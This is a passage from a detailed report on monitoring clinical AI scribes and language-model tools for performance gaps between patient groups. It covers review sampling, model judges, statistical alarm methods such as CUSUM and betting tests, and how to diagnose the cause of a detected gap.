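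Patients also belong to several groups at once. Two sexes, five racial groups, three language categories and three kinds of insurance make 90 combinations. A two-month scribe pilot at UC Davis Health produced 7,545 notes, an average of 84 per combination. Physicians reviewed 356 of them, or about four per combination. A hospital can realistically track only a few combinations it has reason to worry about, such as older patients who need an interpreter. Pooling several months of data would help, and so would pooling data from tasks that use the same capability, as Kellogg and colleagues propose.

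Small groups also create a privacy problem. If a report shows that one of a clinic's two Somali-speaking patients received a note with a stigmatising phrase, staff may be able to identify the patient. Withholding such small counts protects the patient but can hide a real difference between groups. Noori and colleagues recommend limiting access to the logs by role and sharing only de-identified records between hospitals. A small internal team could then see counts that the hospital would not publish.

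### Clinicians' reviews, edits and complaints

The simplest way to score outputs is to ask clinicians to read a sample. In the UC Davis pilot, 31 physicians used an AI scribe and checked some of the drafts from their own visits. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found omissions in 18% of the 356 drafts, invented content in 11.5% and bias in four (1.1%).

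The low figure for bias is not very reassuring. Physicians marked on a form whether the note included or left out anything that might increase the risk of unfair treatment. A physician reading a single note can spot a contemptuous phrase, but not a difference in error rates between groups. Suppose the scribe omitted something from 15% of notes for English speakers and 30% of notes for other patients. If a fifth of patients were not English speakers, the overall rate would be 18%, as in the pilot, and each omission would look like an ordinary mistake.

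Taylor and colleagues linked the reviews to patients' characteristics to describe the sample, but did not report errors by group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 18% and 28%, a hospital would need about 275 reviewed notes from each group. Physicians took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form, so the forms for each group would take about three hours, plus the time to read the notes. Getting physicians to complete the reviews may be harder, since the pilot asked each for 20 and the median physician completed 11.

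Clinicians' edits take less work to collect because the software can record them automatically, but they are hard to interpret. Across the pilot's physicians, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. If one group of patients mostly sees doctors who edit heavily, the scribe will seem to write worse drafts for that group. About 15% of the notes with editing data had no edits, which could mean that the drafts were good or that nobody read them carefully.

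Clinicians' edits can also introduce bias. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 AI-drafted note sections at UC Irvine Health with the clinicians' final versions. They used software to search for 251 stigmatising terms and found at least one in 21.4% of drafts and 24.0% of final versions. Clinicians added a new term to 5,453 sections and removed one from 3,307.

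Both percentages are probably too high. The word "control" accounted for 35% of the matches in the drafts, and it can appear in harmless phrases such as "blood pressure control". The software also counted "non-alcoholic", which is part of the name of a liver disease. The increase is doubtful too, since about two-fifths of it came from "states", as in "the patient states". But clinicians did add terms such as "unreliable" and "poor historian", so a hospital can't assume that the final text is the correct version.

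Zhou and colleagues excluded another 32,034 pairs because the final section was empty. Some of these may have been drafts so poor that the clinician deleted them. A hospital looking for bias should count discarded drafts, because they could be more common for one group.

Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. Singh and colleagues recommend letting patients and clinicians report biased responses at any time. But complaint rates are a poor basis for comparing groups, because a patient has to read the text, notice the problem and know how to report it. Someone who doesn't read English is unlikely to complain about an English note.

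Few clinicians comment either. About 5% of ChatEHR's users gave feedback in its first months (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, 2026). Comments are more useful for finding faults than for measuring them. Shah, Hines and colleagues analysed 107 comments on a scribe made by Canvas Medical (*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, 2026). One clinician reported that the scribe had attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient. The developers then rewrote the instructions on identifying speakers and switched to another speech recognition provider.

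The share of comments that reported errors fell from 79% in September to 30% in December. That may reflect real improvement, but the share is not an error rate, and it would also fall if frustrated clinicians stopped commenting.

### Using a model to judge another model

A hospital that produces thousands of notes a week can't ask clinicians to read them all, but a model judge or similar automated check can score many more. ChatEHR's developers used a method that splits each summary into single claims and checks each one against the patient's record. In 719 summaries from late 2025, they found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it.

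This kind of check depends on the record being accurate. If a scribe has copied an interpreter's mistake into the record, as in the visits that Rabotin and colleagues staged, a summary that repeats the mistake will pass.

An automated score also needs checking against clinicians' judgment. ChatEHR's developers did this for software with a simpler job, sorting users' queries by type. On average, two clinicians agreed with the software's choice of medical task 73.5% of the time and with its choice of language task, such as summarising, 69.5% of the time. Clinicians and software can therefore disagree often even about sorting queries, though these figures do not measure the accuracy of the fact check.

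The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a judge that performs well in one hospital may do worse in another with different patients, records or languages. A judge could also do worse for some groups of patients within the same hospital, even if its overall accuracy is high.

Suppose 10% of notes in each of two groups have an important omission. The judge catches 80% of these in both groups, but it wrongly flags 5% of the remaining notes in group A and 15% in group B. It will flag 12.5% of all notes in group A and 21.5% in group B, a gap of nine points even though the true rates are equal. If group B accounts for a tenth of all notes, the judge's labels will still match clinicians' labels about 93% of the time.

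A hospital can correct for this if clinicians check a sample from each group:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For group B, this gives (21.5 − 15) / (80 − 15), or 10%, which is right. But the precision of the correction depends on the precision of the check. If clinicians read 100 good notes from each group to estimate the false-positive rates, the corrected gap will be uncertain by at least 11 points either way.

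Judges are language models too, so they may also be biased. A hospital can check by running a paired test on its judge, using real outputs as the cases. If the judge's scores change with the patient's identity, part of any gap in live monitoring may come from the judge.

A judge can also drift, and *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* recommends tracking its version and revalidating it periodically. If a gap appears soon after the provider updates the judge, the hospital can rescore old outputs with the new version. Any change in their scores must come from the judge, because the outputs are the same.

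Clinicians' time is the main cost of doing this well. At Canvas Medical, 20 clinicians spent 919 hours writing and validating scoring criteria for 823 cases. A set of criteria cost about $29.50 when a clinician wrote it and $0.02 when a model did. The clinicians found it especially hard to write criteria for treatment plans, which seriously limits fairness monitoring because biased recommendations are most likely to appear there.

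### When the tool changes the outcome

A hospital can also score outputs by what later happened to patients, but clinicians may have acted on the output in the meantime. Noori and colleagues examined this in Bern, where a conventional prediction model called BEACON warns intensive care doctors of circulatory or respiratory failure. Patients had a blood lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms, against 60% of comparison periods without an alarm. After allowing for the time since the last test, the testing rate was 1.84 times as high after an alarm (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62). The alarms may not have caused the extra tests, since doctors could have noticed the same deterioration themselves.

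If alarms led doctors to order more lactate tests, this could considerably affect monitoring. A high lactate level is part of the definition of circulatory failure, so more tests can lead to more recorded failures, and an alarm may seem correct because it prompted the test that confirmed it. If doctors ordered the test more readily after men's alarms than after women's, more of the men's alarms would seem correct.

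Successful treatment has the opposite effect. Suppose a model flags 100 patients in each of two groups, and 50 in each would deteriorate without treatment. Clinicians act quickly for group A and prevent 30 of those cases, but act slowly for group B and prevent only 10. In the records, 20 flagged patients deteriorated in group A and 40 in group B. The model will seem to raise more false alarms for group A, when the real problem is slow care for group B.

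BEACON's risk estimates also depended on when clinicians ordered tests. Among patients within eight hours of circulatory failure, the average estimate fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the last lactate test became older. A group that doctors tested less often could therefore appear to be at lower risk than it was, although Noori and colleagues did not report whether this happened.

One remedy is to score the model while clinicians can't see its output. Bern did this briefly before launch and is now running a trial that compares care with and without the alarms. A hospital could switch an AI scribe off for a random sample of visits and compare the notes that clinicians write themselves. This would take clinicians more time, but it would show whether a gap exists without the scribe.

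### Adjusting for differences between patients

Even if the tool has no effect on outcomes, a raw gap can mislead because groups differ in their illnesses, clinics and clinicians. Suppose a scribe omits something important from 5% of notes on short visits and 20% on long ones, whichever group the patient belongs to:

| | Short visits | Long visits | Notes with an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 8% |
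| Group B | 40% | 60% | 14% |

The raw gap is six points. To adjust for visit length, an analyst applies each group's omission rates to the same mix of visits:

adjusted rate = share of short visits × rate in short visits + share of long visits × rate in long visits

With equal numbers of short and long visits, the adjusted rate is 12.5% in both groups, and the gap disappears.

Whether to adjust for visit length depends on why group B's visits are longer. If its patients have more illnesses to discuss, their worse notes reflect the scribe's trouble with complicated visits, whoever the patient is. But if the visits are longer because they need an interpreter, visit length is part of the reason these patients get worse notes, and adjusting for it would hide the bias the hospital was looking for.

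Other adjustments carry the same danger. Black patients in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues had lower costs than equally ill white patients, so adjusting for past spending could have hidden their unmet need. Adjusting for recorded diagnoses makes patients with undiagnosed illnesses look healthier than they are. If most patients at one noisy clinic belong to the same group, adjusting for clinic removes the effect of the noise from the comparison, even though those patients still get worse notes.

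Adjustment is still useful for finding causes. Because editing habits varied so much at UC Davis, comparing edits among patients of the same physician makes more sense than comparing them across the whole hospital. It is sensible to choose the adjustments before seeing the results, and to report the raw gap alongside the adjusted one, because the raw gap shows which patients are getting worse notes.

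### What deployed programmes have published

Very few programmes have published results by patient group. The most detailed come from BEACON, which is not a language model. Its AUROC for circulatory failure was 0.81 for women and 0.87 for men. For respiratory failure, it was 0.87 for women and 0.89 for men. The difference by age for respiratory failure was larger, with an AUROC of 0.97 for patients under 50 and 0.82 for those aged 65 or over.

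The Bern team also tracked the gap between the sexes over successive 18-day periods. For circulatory failure, the gap once reached 0.31 and briefly triggered a warning. Noori and colleagues think the small number of patients probably caused this. That is plausible, because only 64 of the 212 patients were women, or about ten new female patients per period. They also calculated the gap by subtracting the lower value from the higher one. Ceross and Zhu warned that chance alone makes an unsigned gap like this greater than zero.

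Vanderbilt University Medical Center has built a monitoring dashboard called VAMOS. It lets staff set acceptable ranges for accuracy, drift and fairness, and investigate or pause an algorithm that falls outside them, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative*. *Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team developed it through nine design sessions and eight interviews. Both accounts are about the tool rather than any gaps it has found.

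Vanderbilt is now sharing VAMOS with other health systems, which could help hospitals learn of problems affecting groups that make up few of their own patients. If a hospital with many Hispanic patients finds a problem with an algorithm, another hospital with too few to detect it could act on the warning. This would work only if the hospitals recorded ethnicity and measured performance in the same way.

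Programmes that use large language models have published even less about patient groups. Shah Lab reports that ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions by July 2026. Its developers say performance across patient subgroups is worth monitoring, but their main results break down user feedback by task, not by patient group. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a similar tool at Duke, but does not cover task performance or patient outcomes.

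In San Diego, Noori and colleagues used MedLog to monitor a language model that answers questions for reports on sepsis care. Repeated answers to the same question agreed 95.4% of the time. Noori and colleagues write that they also used the logs to look for differences between patient groups, but they present results by question, not by patient group.

In a 2025 perspective in *NEJM AI*, Chen and Alsentzer apply proposed guidelines for detecting bias to two kinds of deployed system, those that draft replies to patients' messages and mental health chatbots. They argue that older auditing methods are poorly suited to models that read complex text and write human-like answers. They describe a way to look for bias but don't report a series of measured gaps. The two systems need different monitoring because a clinician can edit a drafted reply before the patient sees it, while a chatbot's answer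 may go straight to the user, which leaves no edits to analyse.

### What is known about AI scribes by group

Evidence on AI scribes is similarly thin. Like the six evaluations that Ekstrom examined, the main results from UC Davis and UC Irvine do not compare patient groups. One exception is *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, which describes a comparison of an AI scribe with human scribes across 710 emergency visits. The notes were similar in quality for adults, but the AI's were worse for children, possibly because a parent often speaks for the child, which makes it harder for software to work out who said what.

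In the Dutch study *Ambient scribe in general practice*, van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026) followed 12 general practitioners before and after they started using a scribe. The study reports the doctors' impressions rather than error rates. They found the summaries less accurate when patients switched between languages or several people took part. Interviews with 48 patients revealed no differences in discomfort by age, ethnicity or education. But the researchers did not invite some patients because of a language barrier, so the interviews are weak evidence about the patients whose words a scribe is most likely to record wrongly.

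Tests with staged visits are easier to compare because every scribe is given the same recording. The US Veterans Health Administration tested 11 AI scribes against 18 clinicians and found that the AI notes were consistently worse, according to Respiratory Therapy. TechTarget, apparently describing the same study, reports that the scribes were less consistent than clinicians when the speaker wasn't a native English speaker or wore a mask, or when there was background noise.

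*Clinical AI Scribes Face Speech Variability Test* reports a more favourable result from Bristol, where one scribe performed about equally well with most English accents but had clear weaknesses with some speech characteristics. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since one scribe may handle accents better than most others do.

The best-known figures on race concern speech recognition, not finished notes. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cites a 2020 study of five commercial systems that found average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups spoke identical phrases, so it came from how the systems processed sound, not word choice. These systems are now old, and the language model in a scribe may correct some errors from context, so the figures can't show how large the gap is in today's notes.

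Ekstrom proposes checking a scribe in stages, starting with word errors by language, accent and dialect, then mistakes about who spoke, and finally omissions from the finished note. This would show where a gap begins and whether later steps widen or narrow it.

Vendors may already have some of these figures, but Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, write that commercial secrecy limits access to data on scribes' performance by demographic group. Maxim Topaz, a nursing researcher at Columbia University, told Medical Economics (2025) that practices should contractually require vendors to report regularly by group, and should start their own audits without waiting. A hospital that keeps the drafts and has permission to retain some recordings could run Ekstrom's checks itself.

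## Deciding when a gap is large enough to raise an alarm

A hospital that measures the gap between two patient groups every month will see it change each time, usually by chance, so it needs a rule for how large a gap to investigate. Setting the threshold too high lets real bias continue for longer before anyone notices, but if it is too low, staff waste time on chance variation and may start to ignore the alarms.

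### How many notes it takes to find a gap

In an invented example, a hospital's AI scribe writes 20,000 notes a month, and reviewers check 2,000 of them, chosen at random, for serious errors. Of those 2,000, 200 are for patients who need an interpreter. At release, 5% of notes contain a serious error, whether or not the patient needs an interpreter. Later, the rate rises to 8% for patients who need one.

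The overall error rate barely changes. Reviewers now find 90 errors in 1,800 notes and 16 in the interpreter group's 200, for a total of 106 in 2,000, or 5.3%. Chance alone typically shifts the overall rate by half a percentage point, so someone watching only that rate would not notice the change. The interpreter group's own count is also inconclusive after one month, because chance would produce 16 or more errors in about 4% of months if the group's true rate were still 5%.

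The number of notes needed from the smaller group is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) / r] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the error rate in the smaller group, p₂ is the error rate in the comparison group, and r is how many times larger the comparison group is. The constant 7.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power) and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no gap.

With equal groups, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0736 + 0.0475) / 0.0009, or about 1,055 notes per group. In the example, the comparison group is nine times as large, so the hospital needs about 690 notes from patients who need an interpreter. At 200 a month, collecting them takes almost three and a half months. Reviewing more notes from everyone else would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would only reduce the 690 to about 640.

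This calculation assumes the hospital knows the gap was zero at release. If it also has to estimate the gap at release from a sample, it needs about 1,150 interpreter notes from each period, and the wait after the change grows to almost six months. A signed paired test needs fewer cases because it compares each case with itself.

### Reviewing more notes from small groups

The hospital can shorten the wait without reading more notes, by taking a larger share of them from the smaller group:

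| Interpreter notes reviewed per month | Other notes reviewed per month | Interpreter notes needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,800 | 690 | 3.4 months |
| 500 | 1,500 | 780 | 1.6 months |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,055 | 1.1 months |

Reviewing extra notes from interpreter visits works only while some remain unreviewed. A small clinic that already reviews every interpreter visit has to wait longer or combine its results with other clinics'. The extra interpreter notes also replace notes from other patients, so a gap between, say, insured and uninsured English speakers would take longer to find.

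### Control charts

A control chart shows a measure over time, with limits that mark its normal range. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend these charts for clinical AI because hospitals already use them to monitor the quality of care. The charts help separate the variation that any process has from variation with a special cause, such as a new treatment guideline. For a fairness gap, the steps are:

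1. Measure the gap each month over a baseline period.
2. Calculate the average and the standard deviation of those monthly values.
3. Draw limits, often three standard deviations above and below the average.
4. Investigate any later month that falls outside the limits.

In the invented hospital, the monthly gap varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so the limits are 4.9 points either side of zero. A true gap of three points would cross the upper limit in about one month in six, and the hospital would wait almost six months on average for an alarm. The chart is good at catching a sudden, large change, such as one caused by a faulty update, but poor at catching a small change that lasts.

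Gaps can also vary with the seasons, for example if winter brings more short, hurried visits to one clinic. Feng and colleagues suggest predicting each value from known causes like these and charting the difference between the predicted and observed values.

### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations so that several modest months in a row can raise an alarm. Each month, the hospital calculates:

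new sum = old sum + this month's gap − baseline gap − allowance

If the result is negative, the sum returns to zero. The allowance stops small chance deviations from building up, and the alarm sounds when the sum passes a limit. With a baseline gap of zero, an allowance of 1.5 points and a limit of 4, an invented series looks like this:

| Month | Gap (points) | Gap minus allowance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
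| 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The alarm comes in month six, the third month of the larger gap, although no single month's gap would have crossed the control chart's limit. The allowance in this example is half the gap that the hospital wants to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives common settings: an allowance of half a standard deviation and a limit of four standard deviations. Here those would be 0.8 and 6.5 points, and the alarm would still come in month six.

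Real gaps would vary more than this. Under a standard approximation that allows for chance variation, the CUSUM would take a little over three months on average to detect a lasting three-point gap, compared with almost six for the control chart. Each method would raise a false alarm less than once in ten years.

The hospital also has to decide what to subtract from each measured gap before adding it to the running total. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a simulated CUSUM that subtracts a fixed tolerance of ten percentage points and an allowance of one, with an alarm limit of ten. A steady gap of 15 points adds four points at each observation, so the alarm sounds at the third. A gap that grows from zero to ten points and stays there never raises an alarm. To detect emerging bias, it makes more sense to subtract the gap measured at release instead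 of a fixed tolerance.

Another version of the CUSUM adjusts for differences between patients. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a simulation study of AI for medical images that first estimates how likely a positive result is for each patient from facts such as age and sex. The CUSUM then adds or subtracts an amount that depends on how surprising the actual result is. For scribe errors, a CUSUM designed to detect a doubling of the odds would add 0.64 for an error in a note with an expected risk of 5%, but only 0.51 for one with an expected risk of 20%. This stops a run of difficult visits from setting off the alarm, but it can also hide bias if the visits are difficult because the patients need an interpreter.

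### Adaptive windows

Adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, doesn't need a fixed baseline period. Davis and colleagues used it to decide when the surgical models needed updating. The software works as follows:

1. It keeps a window of recent results and adds each new one.
2. It splits the window at many points and compares the average before each split with the average after it.
3. If the two averages differ by more than chance can plausibly explain, it reports a change and discards the older results.
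4. If they don't, it keeps the whole window, which continues to grow.

ADWIN suits a hospital that does not know when a change might happen. However, comparing so many splits requires a cautious threshold, and small groups may not have enough notes to reach it. If the invented hospital had six months of interpreter notes with 5% errors, then three months with 8%, the usual threshold would be at least five percentage points, so ADWIN would not yet report the three-point rise.

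Discarding old results can also hide unfairness. Once ADWIN has dropped the results from before a change, it compares new results only with the wider gap. A hospital that uses ADWIN should keep its original baseline separately.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

The sample-size formula assumes someone tests the data once, at a time chosen in advance. In practice, people look every month and stop when they see a gap. If a hospital tests each month's notes separately at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the true gap is always zero.

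Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that someone can check as often as they like. An imaginary sceptic starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that one group is worse off. In each round, reviewers take one note from each group, and the stake changes:

new stake = old stake × [1 + λ × (A − B)]

A is 1 if the note for the patient who needs an interpreter has a serious error and 0 if it doesn't, and B is the same for the other patient's note. The sceptic must choose λ, the size of the bet, before seeing the notes. If the error rates are equal, gains and losses balance on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The hospital can therefore check the stake after every pair of notes and raise the alarm if it reaches 20.

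With λ set to 0.25, an error in only the interpreter patient's note multiplies the stake by 1.25, and an error in only the other patient's note multiplies it by 0.75. If 8% of interpreter patients' notes and 5% of other patients' notes contain errors, a month's 200 pairs would include about 15 errors that increase the stake and nine that reduce it. The stake would roughly double each month and reach 20 after about four months.

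That is only slightly longer than the wait for a single planned test. But a bet of 0.25 is almost the best one for this gap, and a real hospital wouldn't know that. Chugg and colleagues have the software adjust the bet as results come in, which usually makes the wait longer. They also describe a version that compares averages of batches, so the hospital could use the other 1,600 notes too.

In experiments on credit, census and health insurance data, repeating an ordinary test without correction produced far too many false alarms. Correcting for the repetition reduced them, but the corrected test was generally slower than the betting method to detect real unfairness.

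### The trade-off between false alarms and delay

Statisticians describe an alarm by its average run length, which is the average time between false alarms, and by its average delay in detecting a real change. Raising the alarm threshold makes false alarms less frequent but lengthens the delay.

*KAISEN* measured both for a CUSUM on fairness gaps, using simulated patients with 16 diseases in three cohorts. The gap was the larger of the differences in sensitivity and false-positive rate between patients with commercial insurance and those with Medicaid or no insurance. The software calculated it for each batch of 1,200 patients. In each of the 48 runs, the researchers made the model miss more ill patients in the disadvantaged group from the twentieth batch onwards.

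| Alarm limit | Real changes detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 batches | 59 | 10 batches |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 batches | 27 | 21 batches |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 batches | 11 | 52 batches |

Even a delay of 2.5 batches means 3,000 patients, and the average delays leave out the changes that the CUSUM never detected. At the middle limit, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort and seven of the eight missed changes came from another, so a limit that works well in one hospital may work badly in the next.

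Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, found a similar problem with CUSUM charts of ordinary hospital care. The results depended on how many patients a hospital treated and how common the bad outcome was, so they studied charts with limits set separately for each hospital and measure. The same reasoning applies to patient groups within one hospital, because gaps for small groups vary more by chance and a single limit would give those groups more false alarms.

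### Many groups and many measures

A hospital that compares ten groups on six measures has 60 results each month. If it tests each at the 5% level, it should expect three false alarms a month when nothing is wrong. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 60, but each test then needs about 2.2 times as many notes to detect the same gap. Detecting the three-point gap would take almost eight months instead of about three and a half.

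Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, point to methods that are less strict, as Benjamini–Hochberg is, but also work for a continuing series of tests. Their paper covers prediction models and explicitly excludes language models, but the arithmetic of multiple testing is the same. The hospital could also choose a few important comparisons in advance, such as omissions in interpreter visits, and use the strictest correction only for the rest. That seems better than making a likely and serious bias as hard to detect as 59 less likely ones.

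Pooling information between groups can help with small numbers. Suppose a language group has 50 reviewed notes and six contain serious errors, a rate of 12%, when the overall rate is 5%. An analyst can combine the two:

estimate = w × the group's own rate + (1 − w) × the overall rate

The weight w is larger when groups really differ a lot, and smaller when the group has few notes:

w = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance from chance)

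If true error rates usually differ between language groups by about two percentage points, the variance between groups is 4. Chance adds a variance of about 9.5 for 50 notes, so w is 0.30 and the estimate is 7.1%. Pooling makes the hospital less likely to overreact to six errors. But if the true rate is 12%, pooling also makes a badly served group look almost normal until more notes arrive, so the hospital should look at the unpooled rate as well.

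### Finding groups that nobody named

The harmed patients may not belong to any group on the hospital's list. They might be older women who need an interpreter and attend one clinic. Software can search for combinations of characteristics that predict errors.

A search through many patient groups will always find some gap. If the invented hospital divided its 2,000 reviewed notes into 90 equal groups of about 22, chance alone would give about two of those groups four or more errors each month, a rate of at least 18%. An analyst who saw only the worst group would think the scribe was performing very badly for those patients. To avoid this mistake, the analyst can search for gaps in one set of notes and then use another set, such as next month's, to test any gaps found. With about 22 notes per group each month, that test could take a long time.

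Dolin and colleagues list identifying affected subgroups as an open problem. For now, a subgroup search is more useful for choosing which notes to read than for proving bias.

### Tests on clinical data and language-model output

Hospitals used these methods long before language models. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, charted low Apgar scores, which indicate that a newborn is in poor condition. They calculated baseline rates for 2001 to 2004, monitored births in 2005, and designed the chart to detect a 50% rise in the odds of a low score. They charted births to first-time mothers separately. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, applied process control to a model that predicts blood culture results in emergency departments.

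There is much less evidence on language models. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* describes an AI scribe programme that set a limit three standard deviations below the average. The limit applied to how often clinicians used the scribe, not to what it wrote.

The best test on a scribe's writing comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, used drafts and clinicians' edits from the rheumatology department, covering the 60 days before and after a known update to the scribe's model. Their method extends the betting idea to changes that nobody specified in advance:

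1. Set aside a sample of notes from before the monitoring starts. The team used 30.
2. Before each new note arrives, have software guess how the notes have changed. In one version, a language model proposes yes-or-no questions about the text.
3. Score the new note on that guess and compare it with the average score of the 30 older notes. If the new note fits the guess better, the stake grows.
4. Add a fresh stake at every note, so that a long quiet period does not count against a later change.
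5. Raise the alarm when the total passes a threshold, which the team chooses to set the average run length.

The versions that learned what to look for detected the update substantially faster than those with a fixed measure. The questions also helped explain what had changed. After the update, clinicians less often had to restructure drafts or delete irrelevant material, and many rheumatologists reported that the notes had improved. The alarm had detected an improvement, so a hospital shouldn't assume that every change is a fault.

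Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues did not compare patient groups, and their data cover one known update in one department. A hospital could run the same monitor separately for patients who need an interpreter, but an alarm in only one group might just mean that group had more notes.

Outside medicine, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested alarms on chatbot answers and summaries scored by a model judge. One common method, which repeats an ordinary test on the most recent scores whenever a new score arrives, raised false alarms in 75% of series in which nothing had changed. When quality fell mildly in only one topic, a single monitor for all topics never detected it, but separate monitors for each topic did. A single monitor could easily miss a decline in one patient group in the same way, as the overall error rate of 5.3% suggests.

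Li also tested a continuous check for drift in the judge, in which the current judge repeatedly rescores a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. This method detected a real change of judge version in all 60 runs and never misattributed it to the system.

None of these studies tested an alarm on a gap between patient groups in a language model's real clinical output.

### Whether the gap matters to patients

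With enough notes, almost any gap becomes statistically significant. If a hospital network reviewed 500,000 notes from each of two groups, it could detect the difference between error rates of 5.0% and 5.1%. But if a clinic found three serious errors in 30 notes for one group, twice the number expected, the gap might not be close to significant. If one of those errors was a missing penicillin allergy, someone should investigate it immediately, whether or not the gap is significant.

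Dolin and colleagues recommend testing whether a decline exceeds a threshold that clinicians consider meaningful, not just whether there is any decline. Chugg and colleagues offer a version of their betting test that does this for gaps. It subtracts the tolerated gap from each result, so the stake tends to grow only if the true gap is larger than the tolerated one.

Tolerating a small gap makes the alarm more useful but slower. The expected wait is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the true gap and the tolerance. If the true gap is three points and the hospital tolerates two, the wait is about nine times as long as with no tolerance. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) reports the same difficulty with conventional models, where audits often remained inconclusive if the gap was close to the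 tolerance. Audits of equal opportunity also needed more data, because only people who truly have the condition count towards sensitivity. If 10% of patients have the condition, only about 20 of every 200 notes a month count.

The right balance depends on how much harm a delay would cause. In the invented hospital, the scribe writes 2,000 notes a month for patients who need an interpreter, so a three-point rise means 60 more serious errors every month. A false alarm might take up a few days of staff time. The hospital should therefore accept considerably more than one false alarm in ten years if that lets it detect the gap a month sooner. For a gap in reading level or tone, it could reasonably wait for stronger evidence.

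### When no alarm sounds

When a chart shows no alarm, there may be no gap, or the hospital may have too few notes to detect one. Suppose reviewers find serious errors in 5% of notes in both groups this month. The measured gap is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.2 to +3.2 percentage points, so a true gap of three points is still possible. After a year of equal results, the interval would narrow to about −0.9 to +0.9 points.

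To claim that the gap is acceptably small, the hospital needs an equivalence test, as in the pain study. If there is no gap, the hospital would need between five and six months to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of two points or more. That is longer than it would need to detect the three-point gap.

In an extreme example from *KAISEN*, the gap between age groups averaged 11 percentage points but was not statistically significant for any of the 16 simulated diseases. The smallest age group contained so few ill patients that the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. *KAISEN* recommends printing the smallest detectable gap next to every result. A hospital would then report "no gap detected, but we could have missed one of up to 33 points", which makes clear that the result doesn't prove fairness.

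## What follows an alarm, and who is obliged to look

After an alarm, a hospital has to confirm that the gap between patient groups is real, find the cause, limit the harm, repair the system and test the repair. A repair aimed at the wrong cause can leave the gap unchanged or create a new one. But the hospital may need to protect patients before it knows the cause.

### Confirming the signal

Many alarms can be false even if each chart rarely produces a false one. If a hospital tracks 20 gaps on separate charts, and each chart produces one false alarm every ten years on average, the hospital will average two false alarms a year. If real changes trigger one more alarm a year, two in three alarms will be false.

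Staff should first rule out a change in the measurement, such as corrected language labels at the registration desk or an update to the model judge. They should then read notes that did not contribute to the alarm. The notes that triggered it contained unusually many errors, possibly by chance, and counting them again cannot rule that out.

Checking an alarm need not take long. In the hypothetical hospital from the previous section, serious errors rose from 5% to 8% in notes for patients who need an interpreter. The scribe writes 2,000 such notes a month and reviewers check 200, so 1,800 unread notes are already on file. Reviewers could test for the three-point rise by reading about 690 of them, which would take about 58 hours at five minutes a note.

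### Finding the cause

For medical AI in general, Rotalinti and colleagues propose diagnosing the problem in stages. Staff first check whether performance has fallen, then whether the patients or the measurements have changed, and finally whether the definition of a correct answer has changed. With a language model, staff also need to check the configuration.

If the hospital has kept its recordings and can still run the earlier configuration, it can put old and recent visits through both versions. The invented hospital might find these rates of serious error in interpreter notes:

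| | Earlier configuration | Current configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Visits from before the change | 5% | 5% |
| Recent visits | 8% | 8% |

Here the cause is a change in the visits, perhaps a less careful interpreting service, so restoring the old model would not help. If the left-hand column were 5% throughout and the right-hand column 8%, the cause would be the configuration. If only the bottom right figure were 8%, the new configuration would be failing on a new kind of visit, and fixing either the configuration or the visits might work.

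If the provider has withdrawn the earlier version, the hospital can't fill in the bottom left figure. It can still run old recordings through the current system and compare the results with the notes on file. Real causes also overlap, and Rotalinti and colleagues describe it as an open problem to work out how much each contributes.

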